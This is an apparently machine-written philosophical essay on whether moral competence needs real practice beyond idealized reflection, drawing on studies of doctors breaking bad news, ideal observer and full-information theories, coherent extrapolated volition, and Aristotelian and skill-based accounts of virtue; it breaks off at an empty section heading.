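# Does Moral Competence Require Practice That Idealized Reflection Cannot Supply?

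## What the question asks

Philosophers have long disagreed about how people become good at moral judgement. A tradition dating back to Aristotle holds that people learn it by acting, making mistakes and being corrected, much as they learn medicine or navigation. The opposing view holds that informed, unhurried thought could in principle reach everything that experience teaches, and that experience is only a slower route people take because they are busy and forgetful. The answer matters in ethics because several theories define what is right, or what is good for a person, by what people would conclude if they reflected under ideal conditions. Developers of AI systems face a version of this question when they try to teach a system good values through written principles, examples and feedback.

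Suppose two doctors must each tell a patient that she is dying. The first has read extensively about how to do this, including protocols, clinical trials and memoirs by bereaved people, but has never had the conversation. The second has read very little but has had the conversation hundreds of times and learned afterwards from patients, relatives and colleagues how it went. Many patients would presumably prefer the second doctor. It is less obvious what the first doctor lacks, and whether more reading and thinking could supply it.

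Interviews give some idea of what the second doctor knows. *Physicians' Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* (Tranberg and Brodin, 2023) reports interviews with 22 physicians in specialties including psychiatry and neurosurgery. One had said "for now" and watched the patient's face change, because the phrase implied a death the physician had not mentioned. Others had met fury, unexpected calm, or a blankness that left them unsure whether the patient had understood anything. Some remembered thinking only about getting the message across in their early conversations. The experienced physicians had learned, when a patient was overwhelmed, to ask what the patient wanted to know instead of what they themselves needed to say. The first doctor can learn this from the study, but he may still fail to notice that the patient in front of him has stopped listening.

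### Moral competence

Moral competence is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it well and act on it reliably. Researchers divide this ability in different ways. Narvaez (2009), in *Assessing Ethical Skills*, uses a model that the psychologist James Rest proposed in 1983. Its four components are sensitivity (noticing what matters), judgement (weighing it), focus (being moved by what one has weighed) and action (carrying it out). Narvaez treats all four as skills that people can learn.

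Noticing the morally relevant features of a situation comes first, and it is easy to overlook because most written cases do it for the reader. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual ethics tests for language models for presenting dilemmas with these features already picked out. A textbook case mentions a patient's estranged son only if he matters. On a ward, the patient may mention him once, between remarks about food and parking, and the clinician has to notice that he could matter.

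Weighing is the part that moral philosophers have studied most. One physician Tranberg and Brodin interviewed had to tell a woman about metastases in her liver when she was hoping to celebrate Midsummer with her children the next day. A doctor in that position has to decide how much her claim to the truth counts and how much that one day counts. Kilov and colleagues divide weighing into judging how important each feature is, saying why it matters, reaching an overall verdict and recognizing what one would still need to find out.

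A doctor can do all of this correctly and then let the shift end without speaking to the patient. Being moved means the conclusion outweighs tiredness, dread and whatever else the doctor would rather do. Carrying out the conclusion is different again, and includes finding the words, slowing down and sitting through the silence that follows.

Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, argue that a person can have one of these parts without the other. They distinguish two sorts of moral expert, one who understands moral questions better than most people and can advise on them, and one who reliably behaves well. Their example of the second sort, taken from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, is Julie, who does the right thing in every situation she meets but, when asked why, shrugs and says only that it was the right thing to do. Bina and colleagues see no need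 to choose between the two sorts. Someone who agrees with them might say that the two doctors have different competences. The definition used here requires both, so the first doctor falls short if he cannot act well, and the second falls short if her habits are good only for the patients she is used to.

Competence also differs from a run of acceptable behaviour. A doctor who recites a script may say the right words to nine patients and do serious harm to the tenth with the same words. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a paper on AI agents, distinguishes moral performance, the production of morally acceptable outputs, from the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The distinction matters in practice because of cases like the tenth patient. A philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued in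 *Nature*, in a passage that UAB quotes, that proof of competence is probably the best evidence that good performance will continue at scale.

### Practice

Practice means acting repeatedly in real situations, where consequences and correction change how the agent acts next. Palliative care clinicians describe their own learning similarly in *Adapting to the emotional complexity of palliative care communication*. They credit conversations that went well and positive and negative feedback from patients and supervisors, as well as formal training.

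Practice requires more than exposure. Servotte, Bragard and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of a Short Role-Play Training on Breaking Bad News*, followed 68 medical students and first-year residents through a rotation in an emergency department. One group spent 160 hours there, while the other spent 156 hours there and four in a course of teaching, role-play and debriefing. Both groups gave bad news to actors at the start and again four weeks later. The group that did only the rotation did not improve significantly, while the group that also took the course raised its score on a standard checklist by a third. Trainees in emergency departments seldom break bad news themselves, and their supervisors are seldom free to comment when they do, so most of those 160 hours contained little practice in the relevant sense. The difference between the groups cannot be attributed to role-play alone, because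 the course also included a lecture and a video, and the group without the course had started from higher scores.

Even long experience of a task may include too little correction. Fallowfield, Jenkins and colleagues (2003), in *Enduring impact of communication skills training*, report on a trial with 160 oncologists, many of them consultants. Half took a three-day course in which they role-played with actors and watched recordings of their own consultations. Three months later, these doctors asked their real patients focused and open questions at a rate 27% higher than the controls did, and responded appropriately to patients' cues at a rate 38% higher. Most of the gains lasted a further year. Spoken expressions of empathy fell by about half over that year, although the recordings suggested that some doctors had moved to nods and touch, which the coding largely missed. All of these oncologists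 had talked to cancer patients before the course and evidently still had something to learn. The second doctor's hundreds of conversations therefore count as practice only to the extent that she found out how they went and changed what she did.

Imitation differs from practice in another way. A student who borrows a consultant's phrases does act, but the phrases were shaped by someone else's corrections, and he may keep using them however the patient reacts. Thinking about cases involves no real patient. An imagined patient reacts only in ways the person imagining her has thought of, and no one is affected if he is wrong. Role-play lies in between, since the learner acts and another person responds, but there is no dying patient.

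### Idealized reflection and reflective equilibrium

Idealized reflection is the thinking an agent would do with full information, ample time and no errors of reasoning. Nobody has ever done it, but philosophers use it as a standard, and their theories differ over how much of the actual person the ideal thinker keeps. A more modest, human version is the moral expert whom Peter Singer described in 1972 and whom Bina and colleagues discuss, a person who knows moral concepts and arguments well and has "ample time to gather information and think about it". The first doctor is close to being that expert. His method would become idealized reflection if he never ran out of time or facts and never reasoned badly.

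Reflective equilibrium is the state that a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. A doctor might believe that patients should always hear the truth at once, remember a patient for whom that would have been cruel, and then give up either the principle or the judgement about that patient. John Rawls, who proposed the method, wanted it to start from considered judgements, which Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes as made "under idealized circumstances and without errors". For Rawls, this meant that the person should be reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and without a stake in the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the wide form of the method also considers every principle that might plausibly fit and all the arguments for and against each one, and that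 Rawls doubted anyone could ever finish. A doctor who has never had such a conversation with a patient has fewer judgements to start from, and all of them are second-hand.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for practice runs as follows.

(1) Moral competence includes abilities beyond knowing true principles.

(2) Some of these abilities can be acquired only through practice.

(3) Idealized reflection contains no practice.

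(4) So idealized reflection cannot supply the whole of moral competence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and the words keep the same meaning throughout. It concerns what reflection can supply by itself. An agent who had already practised for thirty years might bring the abilities to her reflection, which is consistent with the argument.

Premise 1 is easy to accept on a reading too weak to matter to theories of idealized reflection. The argument threatens those theories when the abilities needed beyond true principles include noticing or weighing considerations. An ideal thinker who lacked these abilities would be liable to reach wrong or incomplete conclusions, however well he reasoned from the considerations he had noticed. If the only missing abilities were those needed to carry out a decision, such as a steady voice and the nerve to stay in the room, a defender of idealized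 reflection could accept the conclusion and change almost nothing in the theory, since nobody thought that reflection supplies them.

Most of the difficulty lies in premise 2, which people assert in versions of very different strength. They may mean that practice is how humans usually learn these abilities, that it is the only way humans can learn them, or that it is necessary for any agent at all, whatever its memory, body or history. The most readily available evidence supports the first claim and is easily mistaken for evidence for the other two.

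*Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that is close to the case of the two doctors. The trial randomly assigned 51 health care students and clinicians to spend 30 minutes either talking with a simulated cancer patient, with automated feedback, or reading about the same skills. Everyone talked with an actor playing a patient before and after, on the same day. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.67 in the group that practised and from 0.59 to 0.65 in the group that read. This is decent evidence that half an hour of practice with feedback teaches more than half an hour of reading, though the readers started higher and the two groups finished almost level. It is hard to say how much of the readers' improvement came from the reading and how much from their first conversation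 with an actor, which was itself a little practice. We also can't tell from a difference after thirty minutes what a reader could achieve in thirty years, let alone with unlimited time and no mistakes.

Showing that people become morally competent only through practice, rather than usually, requires evidence that those without practice fail however much they read and think. For most of history people became immune to measles by catching it, but a doctor in 1900 who inferred that there could be no other way would have been wrong. Extending the claim from humans to any agent is harder still. Gilbert Ryle observed, as Bina and colleagues recount, that someone could learn the whole theory of skiing and still be unable to get down a slope. That is true of people, but other agents may differ. A child learns to walk by falling over, whereas a foal can stand within an hour or two of birth. If people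 need practice because their attention is narrow and their habits change slowly, an agent without those limits might not need it.

This matters to the argument because the ideal thinker is not an ordinary human. By stipulation he forgets nothing and never reasons badly, and it would be odd to assume that he keeps every other limit on human learning. He might keep ordinary human psychology on a theory about what a particular person would want if she were better informed, and then it may be enough that humans can learn only through practice. Otherwise, premise 2 has to hold for any agent, and studies of medical students will not establish that.

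Different findings bear on each premise. Premise 1 would be much weaker if good judgement were codifiable, meaning that it could be stated as principles that people without the relevant experience could apply correctly. It would be stronger if people sometimes know the right principles and can argue for them, but still fail to notice what matters in a particular situation.

Premise 2 depends partly on whether argument alone can change how people behave, and for how long, or whether it changes only the opinions they report. If argument could do everything practice does, the claim that humans can learn only through practice would be false. If some experiences teach what nobody could have known beforehand, that would support premise 2, though having an experience once is not yet practice. A single AI system would refute the claim about any agent if it noticed what mattered and weighed it well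 in situations unlike its training, without ever having acted and been corrected. A system that failed to do this would show only that its own kind of training was not enough.

Whether premise 3 is safe depends on what full information includes. Suppose the ideal thinker can run through every conversation with the dying patient in perfect detail, see exactly how she would respond to each sentence, and adjust. He still has not practised, since practice by definition takes place in real situations, but it is no longer clear what practice would add. A defender of the argument could widen the definition so that accurate simulation counts as practice. That would make premise 2 easier to believe, but premise 3 would then be false of any thinker who reflects in this way.

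## What idealized reflection is meant to do

Whether idealized reflection contains any practice, as premise 3 denies, depends on whose account of it one takes. Philosophers have described the ideal in quite different ways, though most of their theories share a general form:

X is valuable for A if and only if, and because, A would value X after procedure P.

Here A is a person, X is anything she might want or approve of, and P is some improvement in her thinking. The words "and because" mean that, on a theory of this form, A's improved response makes X valuable for her, and there is no earlier fact about X's value that her response has to get right. A thermometer reading of 39 degrees, by contrast, indicates a fever but does not cause it.

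Philosophers add P because people's actual wishes are a poor guide. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. If wanting something made it good for her, the marriage would be good for her. Moral opinions raise the same problem. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, points out that if disapproving of an act made it wrong for you, you could never be mistaken and would have no use for reflection. P allows for error by separating what A thinks now from what she would think if she were better placed.

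### What the main versions add

Roderick Firth's ideal observer, from 1952, is the most remote from ordinary people. Firth held that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to an online summary from the Swiss university EPFL, the observer knows every non-moral fact, is "omnipercipient", disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Omnipercipience means picturing any fact as vividly as if one were perceiving it. Firth thus adds unlimited information and vividness, but no time, argument or company, since the observer has nothing to work out. The observer need not be an improved version of A, so the theory fits the general form only loosely. He can fully picture a dying patient's fear without ever having had to speak to her. Premise 3 looks safe here, apart from the odd requirement that he be otherwise normal.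 A normal adult has broken promises and faced the people he let down, and it is unclear whether the observer keeps that history or only the temperament it left him with.

In 1979, Richard Brandt asked which of an actual person's desires would survive if she brought the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. He limited these facts to what the science and evidence of her day supported. He called the process cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as irrational if the process would extinguish it. Suppose a young doctor dreads telling patients the truth because the first one she told collapsed. Each time the dread rises, she reminds herself how patients usually respond, until the dread fades or it becomes clear that it won't. This repetition makes Brandt's procedure more like practice than Firth's is, because it changes the person gradually, which a single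 inference seldom does. But the procedure gives her no responses from patients and no consequences of her own actions that could correct her.

John Rawls's reflective equilibrium adds argument. Smith (2025) explains in *The Ethics of Agency* that when a principle and a verdict conflict, the person keeps whichever she is more confident of. In the wide form, she also weighs the views of other people in her community, but only as a source of principles, verdicts and reasons. According to Smith, a difficulty is that two people who start from different judgements can both reach equilibrium, and nothing in the method excludes a starting point that most of us would find appalling.

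The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the person brings to the method. In his 1951 paper on the subject, Rawls explicitly made lived experience a qualification for a competent judge, who should know the human interests at stake from having enjoyed the relevant goods in his own life or, failing that, from imagining them. The reflection that follows involves no practice, but practice may have shaped the judgements it starts from. Rawls also offered his method as a way of justifying moral beliefs and avoided saying what makes them true, so he did not commit himself to the words "and because".

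Full-information accounts, on which what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew everything relevant, bring in experience less explicitly. In *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) reconstructs how such an account, P, came to require more and more. A man may want a strong drug because he does not know its long-term effects, so P must require information about what he wants. He also needs to know the alternatives and be able to understand what he learns. Even then, he cannot sensibly prefer one of two films without knowing how each would affect him, and Shemmer thinks that only someone who has experienced them could know this. P therefore ends up requiring a person to have experienced every life open to him, which Sobel and Connie Rosati have argued nobody could do. Someone who had lived all those lives would have acted and been corrected in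 every one of them, so premise 3 would be false of him.

In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the informed self acts as an adviser. If an uneducated labourer knew everything, he might come to love difficult proofs, but that does not make it good for him to attempt one now. Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual person to want in his actual situation. The adviser must be "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in thinking. Railton does not mention experience in his definition, so premise 3 is true of the adviser only if he can be vividly informed about a life without having lived it.

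Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different purpose, which was to say what a very powerful AI should aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more adds information, and thinking faster adds time and intelligence. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way if he had another week. Being more the people we wished we were removes motives that people disown. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. Fred actually hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would not count the decision to kill as what Fred really wants.

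Growing up together adds other people to the reflection, in a more demanding way than Rawls does. Yudkowsky explains that the AI has to model people dealing with one another, rather than someone making every decision alone in a padded cell, partly because social forces help to make people nicer. Growing up among other people involves acting, hurting some of them and hearing about it. If the phrase means that, the people in the extrapolation have practised, and premise 3 is false of them. But the AI only predicts how this growing up would go, so premise 3 can hold only if practice inside a prediction is not really practice.

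Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed a "long reflection" for actual people, in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would spend a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, argues for patience because serious injustices remain, including those to billions of animals raised for meat, even though persecution has declined over the centuries. In interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with greater intelligence and empathy than people have now. AI systems might help by supplying arguments and perhaps by "creating new moral experiences", while people kept the final judgement. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one of several possible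 ways to put society on track for a very good future.

This version adds time, argument and other people on an enormous scale, and it can hardly exclude lived experience, because ten billion people would be raising children and quarrelling with neighbours throughout. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post, adds that they could not do the work from an armchair, because to know that a Stone Age tribe has the wrong view of the world, one would at least have to talk to its members and see things as they do. The long reflection does exclude practice at the decision it is meant to prepare for, since nobody can settle the galaxy, find out that it was a mistake and do it better next time. A critic who wants premise 3 to hold of the collective versions would have to remove the other people and the history, which proponents included deliberately.

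### Setting a standard and being able to meet it

Yudkowsky introduces his proposal with a story about Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that, in the sense that matters, Fred wants box B. A friend who knows where the diamond is could tell him, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond to box A, or let him make the mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. If the friend hands him box B, Fred gets what he would have wanted with better information but remains as careless as he was. If the friend lets him open the empty box, he goes without the diamond but may become better at choosing.

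A theory of idealized reflection can set a standard of what is good without making anyone able to meet it. It can identify the right box, for example, without making Fred less careless. Similarly, one could define the best move in any chess position as the move a perfect program picks. Even if this definition were flawless, a beginner who accepted it would play no better. Or suppose that what is good for a dying patient is whatever her fully informed self would want for her. The doctor who has only read about conversations with dying patients can accept this and still miss the moment when she stops listening. He may not even know what her informed self would want. Sobel mentions a common complaint about these theories, that nobody could know much about what such an idealized person would want. That is a serious practical drawback, but it does not show that the theories are wrong about what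 makes something good.

Firth and Railton were mainly trying to set the standard. The argument for practice therefore threatens their theories only if setting the standard takes practised abilities, and Railton's account of the adviser gives some reason to think it does. As Shemmer points out, the adviser cannot simply pass on his own desires. He may want fine wine because he has developed a palate for it, while the actual person would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. The adviser has to adjust for this, and Railton does not say by what rule. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means aiming at the other person's good, which the theory was supposed to define. Experienced doctors say that much of what they learned from their patients was how to adjust advice to the person who has to live with it. If this skill can be learned only through practice,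 the adviser needs practice before he can set the standard.

A defender could include the skill in P. *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), a dissertation, makes the related proposal that the best ideal observer theory would borrow features from virtue theory, and vice versa. One could then stipulate an observer who notices and weighs things as a practised person does, without saying how the observer learned to. The long reflection needs no such stipulation, since real people would go through it and might come out wiser. They might also produce an excellent theory while very few of them became good at practical work such as nursing.

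### Why idealize?

Anyone who writes a trait into P, whether information, calm or a nurse's eye for distress, needs a reason for choosing it. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that theorists who accept the words "and because" have trouble giving one. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, if A's responses track a value that is already there, being informed and calm can help her track it accurately. Theorists who think that her responses make the value cannot give this explanation, so it is hard to see why her actual responses are not good enough.

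Enoch considers other reasons for idealizing. One is that idealized responses yield more believable verdicts than actual ones do. He grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks that adjusting a theory until its verdicts look right is ad hoc. Another is that ordinary people try to inform themselves before they trust their desires. Enoch replies that they do so because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is a value to be discovered. The one defense he allows is to say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and to offer the ideal as a replacement for it. Sobel observes that many prominent idealizers meant their theories this way, so the concession is a large one.

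Sobel's main reply is that the idealized response does track facts about what an option would be like. A careful tester who wants to find out which ice cream someone likes best varies the order of the flavours and has her cleanse her palate between them. These precautions ensure that she responds to the actual flavour and not to a trace of toothpaste, and they don't require that there be a correct favourite apart from her own liking. Likewise, someone who wants a thing only because she misunderstands it does not, in a sense, want that thing at all. Sobel thinks the idealization is meant to provide what Henry Sidgwick had asked for, a perfect forecast of the desired outcome, "emotional as well as intellectual".

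Sobel's reply answers Enoch well on information and vividness. It also gives a reason to add lived experience to P wherever nothing else would show A what an option is like. It does less to explain why P should include calm. In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a man trapped by a boulder must cut off his own hand or die. He may know exactly what that would be like, and this may be why he cannot bring himself to want it. Sobel's reply also gives no reason to add skill, since someone can accurately predict how a difficult conversation would go without being able to conduct it. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can say that practised people see those facts better, but a theorist who denies such facts needs another reason to want a practised thinker. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's reply and titled his answer *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

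### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith's best guess about what value is had been a theory of this kind, but he came to doubt that it could do what people hoped. His doubts begin with the fact that no human brain could hold full information. He therefore imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, called galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which light bounces among tiny mirrored machines, computing something for which the ordinary Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe could instead create a world of puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that a human cannot, or he may just have become alien. If his response is what makes something valuable, there is no further standard to check that response against.

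There may also be many galaxy Joes. People's values depend on whom they meet and what they read first, and this could be true even of someone who eventually reads everything. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. A P that includes the novel may yield a different Joe from a P that leaves it out, and the facts do not determine whether the novel gives its readers insight or subjects them to a kind of brainwashing.

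One might let A choose the idealization procedure P. If she chooses using her present attitudes, they may conflict, and she can no longer be mistaken about the procedure, although P was supposed to make room for mistakes. If she chooses using her idealized attitudes, we must already know how to idealize them, just as a committee that wants to choose its voting rule by using the best voting rule must already know which rule is best. Requiring a procedure that she would approve of after undergoing it does not help much, because a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

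Carlsmith's last worry is that the theory makes people passive. Suppose that A ought to do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has it. When she asks what to do, the theory's answer is whatever a fully informed A would do, but she is already that person. At some point she has to choose. Carlsmith thinks that such choices partly create the self whose values are in question, and that we should treat hypothetical selves as advisers we are free to ignore.

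A defender of idealizing has several replies. Different procedures might converge. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge, and has said that if they did not, he would be more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact to find. Convergence may also matter less than it seems, since some cases can be clear even when others are not. Some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness starts, and Carlsmith accepts that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to torture cats. Yudkowsky, who had foreseen something like galaxy Joe, suggested in a passage he was already revising that selves too alien for us to understand should have much more power to forbid than to command. Under that rule, galaxy Joe might be able to stop the puppies but would not get the mirrors he wants.

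A defender can answer the charge of passivity by saying that the theory only sets a standard and was never meant to choose for anyone. This is a fair reply for people who still fall short of the ideal, but it is less help to the fully informed A, who has no better-placed self left to consult.

Practice may keep people's values closer together than solitary thought does, since a doctor whose patients keep correcting her is unlikely to develop values far from theirs. But doctors who train on different wards, under different supervisors, also come to care about different things. Practice does not remove the need for a standard either, because nobody can call a patient's reaction a correction without some view of what the doctor should have done. And where Carlsmith is right that a choice creates a value, there is no error for practice to correct.

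## Practical wisdom as a skill learned by doing

In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people acquire virtues of character, such as courage and justice, through habit, whereas they owe the intellectual virtues mostly to teaching. He contrasts virtues of character with the senses. A child has sight before using it, but people learn to build or play the lyre by doing it. Aristotle thinks virtue is like these skills: "we become just by doing just acts". People can form good or bad habits because their nature does not settle which, whereas you could not train a stone to rise even by throwing it upwards ten thousand times.

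Aristotle considers the objection that someone who does just acts seems to be just already, as someone who writes grammatical sentences already knows grammar. He replies that a person can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or at someone else's suggestion. Similarly, a girl who gives her brother half the cake because her father is watching has done a just thing without being just. To be just, she would have to know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. Aristotle thinks that knowledge counts for little here and that the other two conditions come from doing just acts often. He compares people who discuss philosophy instead of doing just acts to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but do nothing the doctor ordered.

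### How habit changes what a person sees

Aristotle means habituation to change feelings as well as behaviour. Suppose two people turn down another drink, and one is glad to go home sober while the other resents it all evening. Aristotle counts only the first as temperate, because he takes the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as the sign of a person's character. He agrees with Plato that children need an upbringing that teaches them to enjoy and dislike the right things.

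Feelings in turn affect what a person notices. Aristotle says that pleasure and pain distort beliefs about what to do, though not beliefs about the angles of a triangle, and that a person ruined by them no longer sees what he should aim at. A doctor who dreads tears may take a patient's silence for composure, because that interpretation lets him leave the room. Learning more facts about silence won't help him much if dread influences which facts come to mind. Carron's *Virtue Habituation and the Skill of Emotion Regulation* connects habituation with learning to regulate emotion. If that is right, a doctor who has sat through many such silences notices more in part because he fears them less.

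Practical wisdom, or phronesis, is the settled ability to see and do what is right in particular cases. Aristotle lists it among the intellectual virtues but thinks it takes years of experience. He observes that young people can become excellent mathematicians, yet nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. Mathematics deals with abstractions, while practical wisdom also concerns particulars, which become familiar only with time. For example, someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do more for people's health than someone who knows that light meat is healthy but not which meats are light. A young man can also repeat the right words about how to live without really believing them.

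The chicken example supports Aristotle less than he needs, because a cook can tell a stranger in one sentence that chicken is light, and a thinker with full information would know this and every similar fact. His observation about the young does not isolate practice either, since a twenty-year-old has had less time both to live and to reflect on life. Aristotle has a better case when he compares practical wisdom to seeing that a figure is a triangle, where argument has to stop and a person has to simply see it. If only practice can train this kind of seeing, premise 2 is true. Aristotle asserts roughly this about human beings, and several modern philosophers have tried to explain how the training works.

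### Annas on routine and skill

The philosopher Julia Annas distinguishes mere routine from the kind of skill that virtue resembles. Her example of routine, which MacIver (2021) quotes in an online notebook, is getting to work every morning. This takes some ability, but most people soon stop improving at it. In *Intelligent Virtue*, Annas gives the skills that virtue resembles two marks. The first is the need to learn. A learner has to understand what she is taking from her teacher, so a piano pupil who copies her teacher's wrong notes along with his phrasing has not understood what he is teaching. The second is the drive to aspire, the wish to do the thing better and eventually to direct one's own improvement. Stichter, in *Virtue as a Skill*, quotes Annas as adding that nobody can attain virtue and then sit back.

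Annas imagines a young person who thinks of bravery as something warriors have and then sees a friend with cancer being brave in hospital. The friend has no enemy to fight and nowhere to run, so the young person is confused about what bravery is. To learn from the friend, the young person has to work out what the two cases have in common.

Thinking is therefore part of practice as Annas understands it. The learner acts, asks what she was trying to do, and acts differently next time. A defender of premise 2 who accepts this must show that the thinking depends on the doing, rather than simply contrast the two. Perhaps the learner would never have been puzzled about bravery if she had not visited her friend.

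### The Dreyfus brothers' five stages

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave reflection a smaller role. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), they describe five stages through which people learn to drive or play chess, and suggest that people become good at ethics in the same way.

A novice driver follows rules that need no experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed, and stalls when the car is loaded and the road is steep. An advanced beginner changes gear when the engine sounds strained. No description can replace hearing a few engines strain, so instructions at this stage assume some experience. A competent driver notices too many features to attend to them all, so she has to choose a plan that determines which ones matter. Nobody can give her a rule for choosing the plan, so she feels responsible for the result and is shaken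 if the car begins to skid.

Those feelings move her on to the next stage. A proficient driver approaching a wet bend senses at once that she is going too fast but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator, while an expert lifts her foot without having to decide. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill*, Rousse and Dreyfus present a later version with six stages, in which the early learner still works from rules and maxims.

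In the ethical example, a child has learned never to lie. A known killer asks where the child's friend is, the child tells the truth, and the friend dies. The child feels guilty and adopts a better maxim, perhaps that one should not lie unless the truth could seriously hurt someone. That maxim also fails, and the child regrets that too. After enough such cases, the child has grown into an expert who lies or tells the truth as the situation requires, without consulting a maxim.

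On this account, the learner has to be emotionally involved and feel satisfaction or regret at the results of her own responses, which might not happen when she only reads about the same cases. Those feelings gradually refine her later responses. When an expert has no intuition about an unfamiliar situation, she has to fall back on principles like a beginner, and the Dreyfuses expect her to do worse. They do value another kind of deliberation, in which an expert questions her intuition by reviewing how she came to see the situation that way, looking for details she had dismissed and talking to people who see it differently.

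The Dreyfuses' evidence comes mostly from fields other than ethics. In one experiment, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers, given as beeps at about one number a second, while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. This suggests that a strong player can choose good moves with little conscious calculation, but the experiment tested only one man, he had played chess for years, and every chess game ends in a clear result. The Dreyfuses acknowledge this limit and present their view of ethics as what would follow if ethics is a form of expertise like the others.

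### Stichter's deliberate practice

The philosopher Matt Stichter defends the stronger claim that virtues are skills. He relies on psychological research on experts and, according to Bina and colleagues, criticizes the Dreyfuses for giving too little psychological support for their stages. The research he cites indicates that people reach an acceptable level at most activities and then stop improving, however long they continue. To improve further, they need deliberate practice, which means attempting things they can't yet do, seeking feedback and planning how to correct specific faults. A common estimate is that expertise takes ten years, or 10,000 hours, of deliberate practice.

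Stichter gives a large role to self-regulation, because nobody has a coach for ten years of ordinary life. The learner sets a goal, chooses how to pursue it, monitors her progress and adjusts. As parts of the task become automatic, she can attend to harder ones. A doctor who no longer has to search for words can watch the patient's face, and once she is used to doing that, she may notice that a relative in the corner has not spoken. Stichter thinks the resulting intuitions are flexible responses to a situation, but he warns that they are only as good as the practice behind them, since quick judgements can also come from crude mental shortcuts.

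If Stichter is right, few people are fully virtuous, because few people practise anything that hard. He does not see this as an objection. Most drivers are safe without being experts, and the law doesn't require them to be experts. Narvaez compares moral judgement to music, in which nearly everyone learns to carry a tune from general experience but nobody becomes a violinist that way.

### Whether experts must give reasons

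These writers disagree about what an expert should be able to say. Annas follows Plato in distinguishing a skill from a knack, which people can pick up by trying or watching. In a 1995 article also called *Virtue as a Skill*, she argues that the ancient philosophers who compared virtue to skill were thinking of someone who understands the principles of a field and can use them to justify particular actions. On this view, a virtuous person who can say only that an action seemed right has not fully learned the skill.

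The Dreyfuses think this gets expertise backwards. They hold that principles help at the early stages but that no principle underlies an expert's response, so an expert pressed for one will give a platitude, such as that she tries to make the world a better place. Stichter, in *Ethical Expertise* (2007), argued that research on experts conflicts with Annas's account of skill and fits Aristotle's. In his later work he points out that experts often can't say why they saw a situation as they did, and that their explanations often don't match their behaviour. But he leaves open whether we should expect more of a virtuous person than of a chess master.

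He also mentions a practical harm of demanding reasons. Patricia Benner studied nurses with a record of life-saving decisions in emergencies. Many of them could not fully explain how they had known what to do. Hospitals took the nurses' judgements less seriously than doctors' and gave the nurses less power, because they assumed that people who can't explain something don't know it.

Another study of nurses shows how misleading that assumption is, though it doesn't entirely favour the Dreyfuses. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not say how. By asking them about particular incidents, researchers identified a set of cues, including some that were missing from the medical literature and a few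 that were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers checked the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a course for new staff. Others could therefore put into words and teach at least part of what the nurses knew but could not at first explain. How far this is possible for moral judgement depends on whether it can be codified.

Annas's requirement therefore seems too strict as a test of whether someone has a skill, but more plausible as a test of whether others should trust someone's moral judgement. A blood test eventually shows whether the nurse was right about the infection. There is no comparable test when two experienced people disagree about whether to tell a patient the truth, and their reasons are among the few things anyone else can check. Bina and colleagues make a related point about people who respond faultlessly by their own society's standards.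 A later generation may find those standards cruel, and people who can't explain their responses have little to say in reply.

### Where virtue and skill come apart

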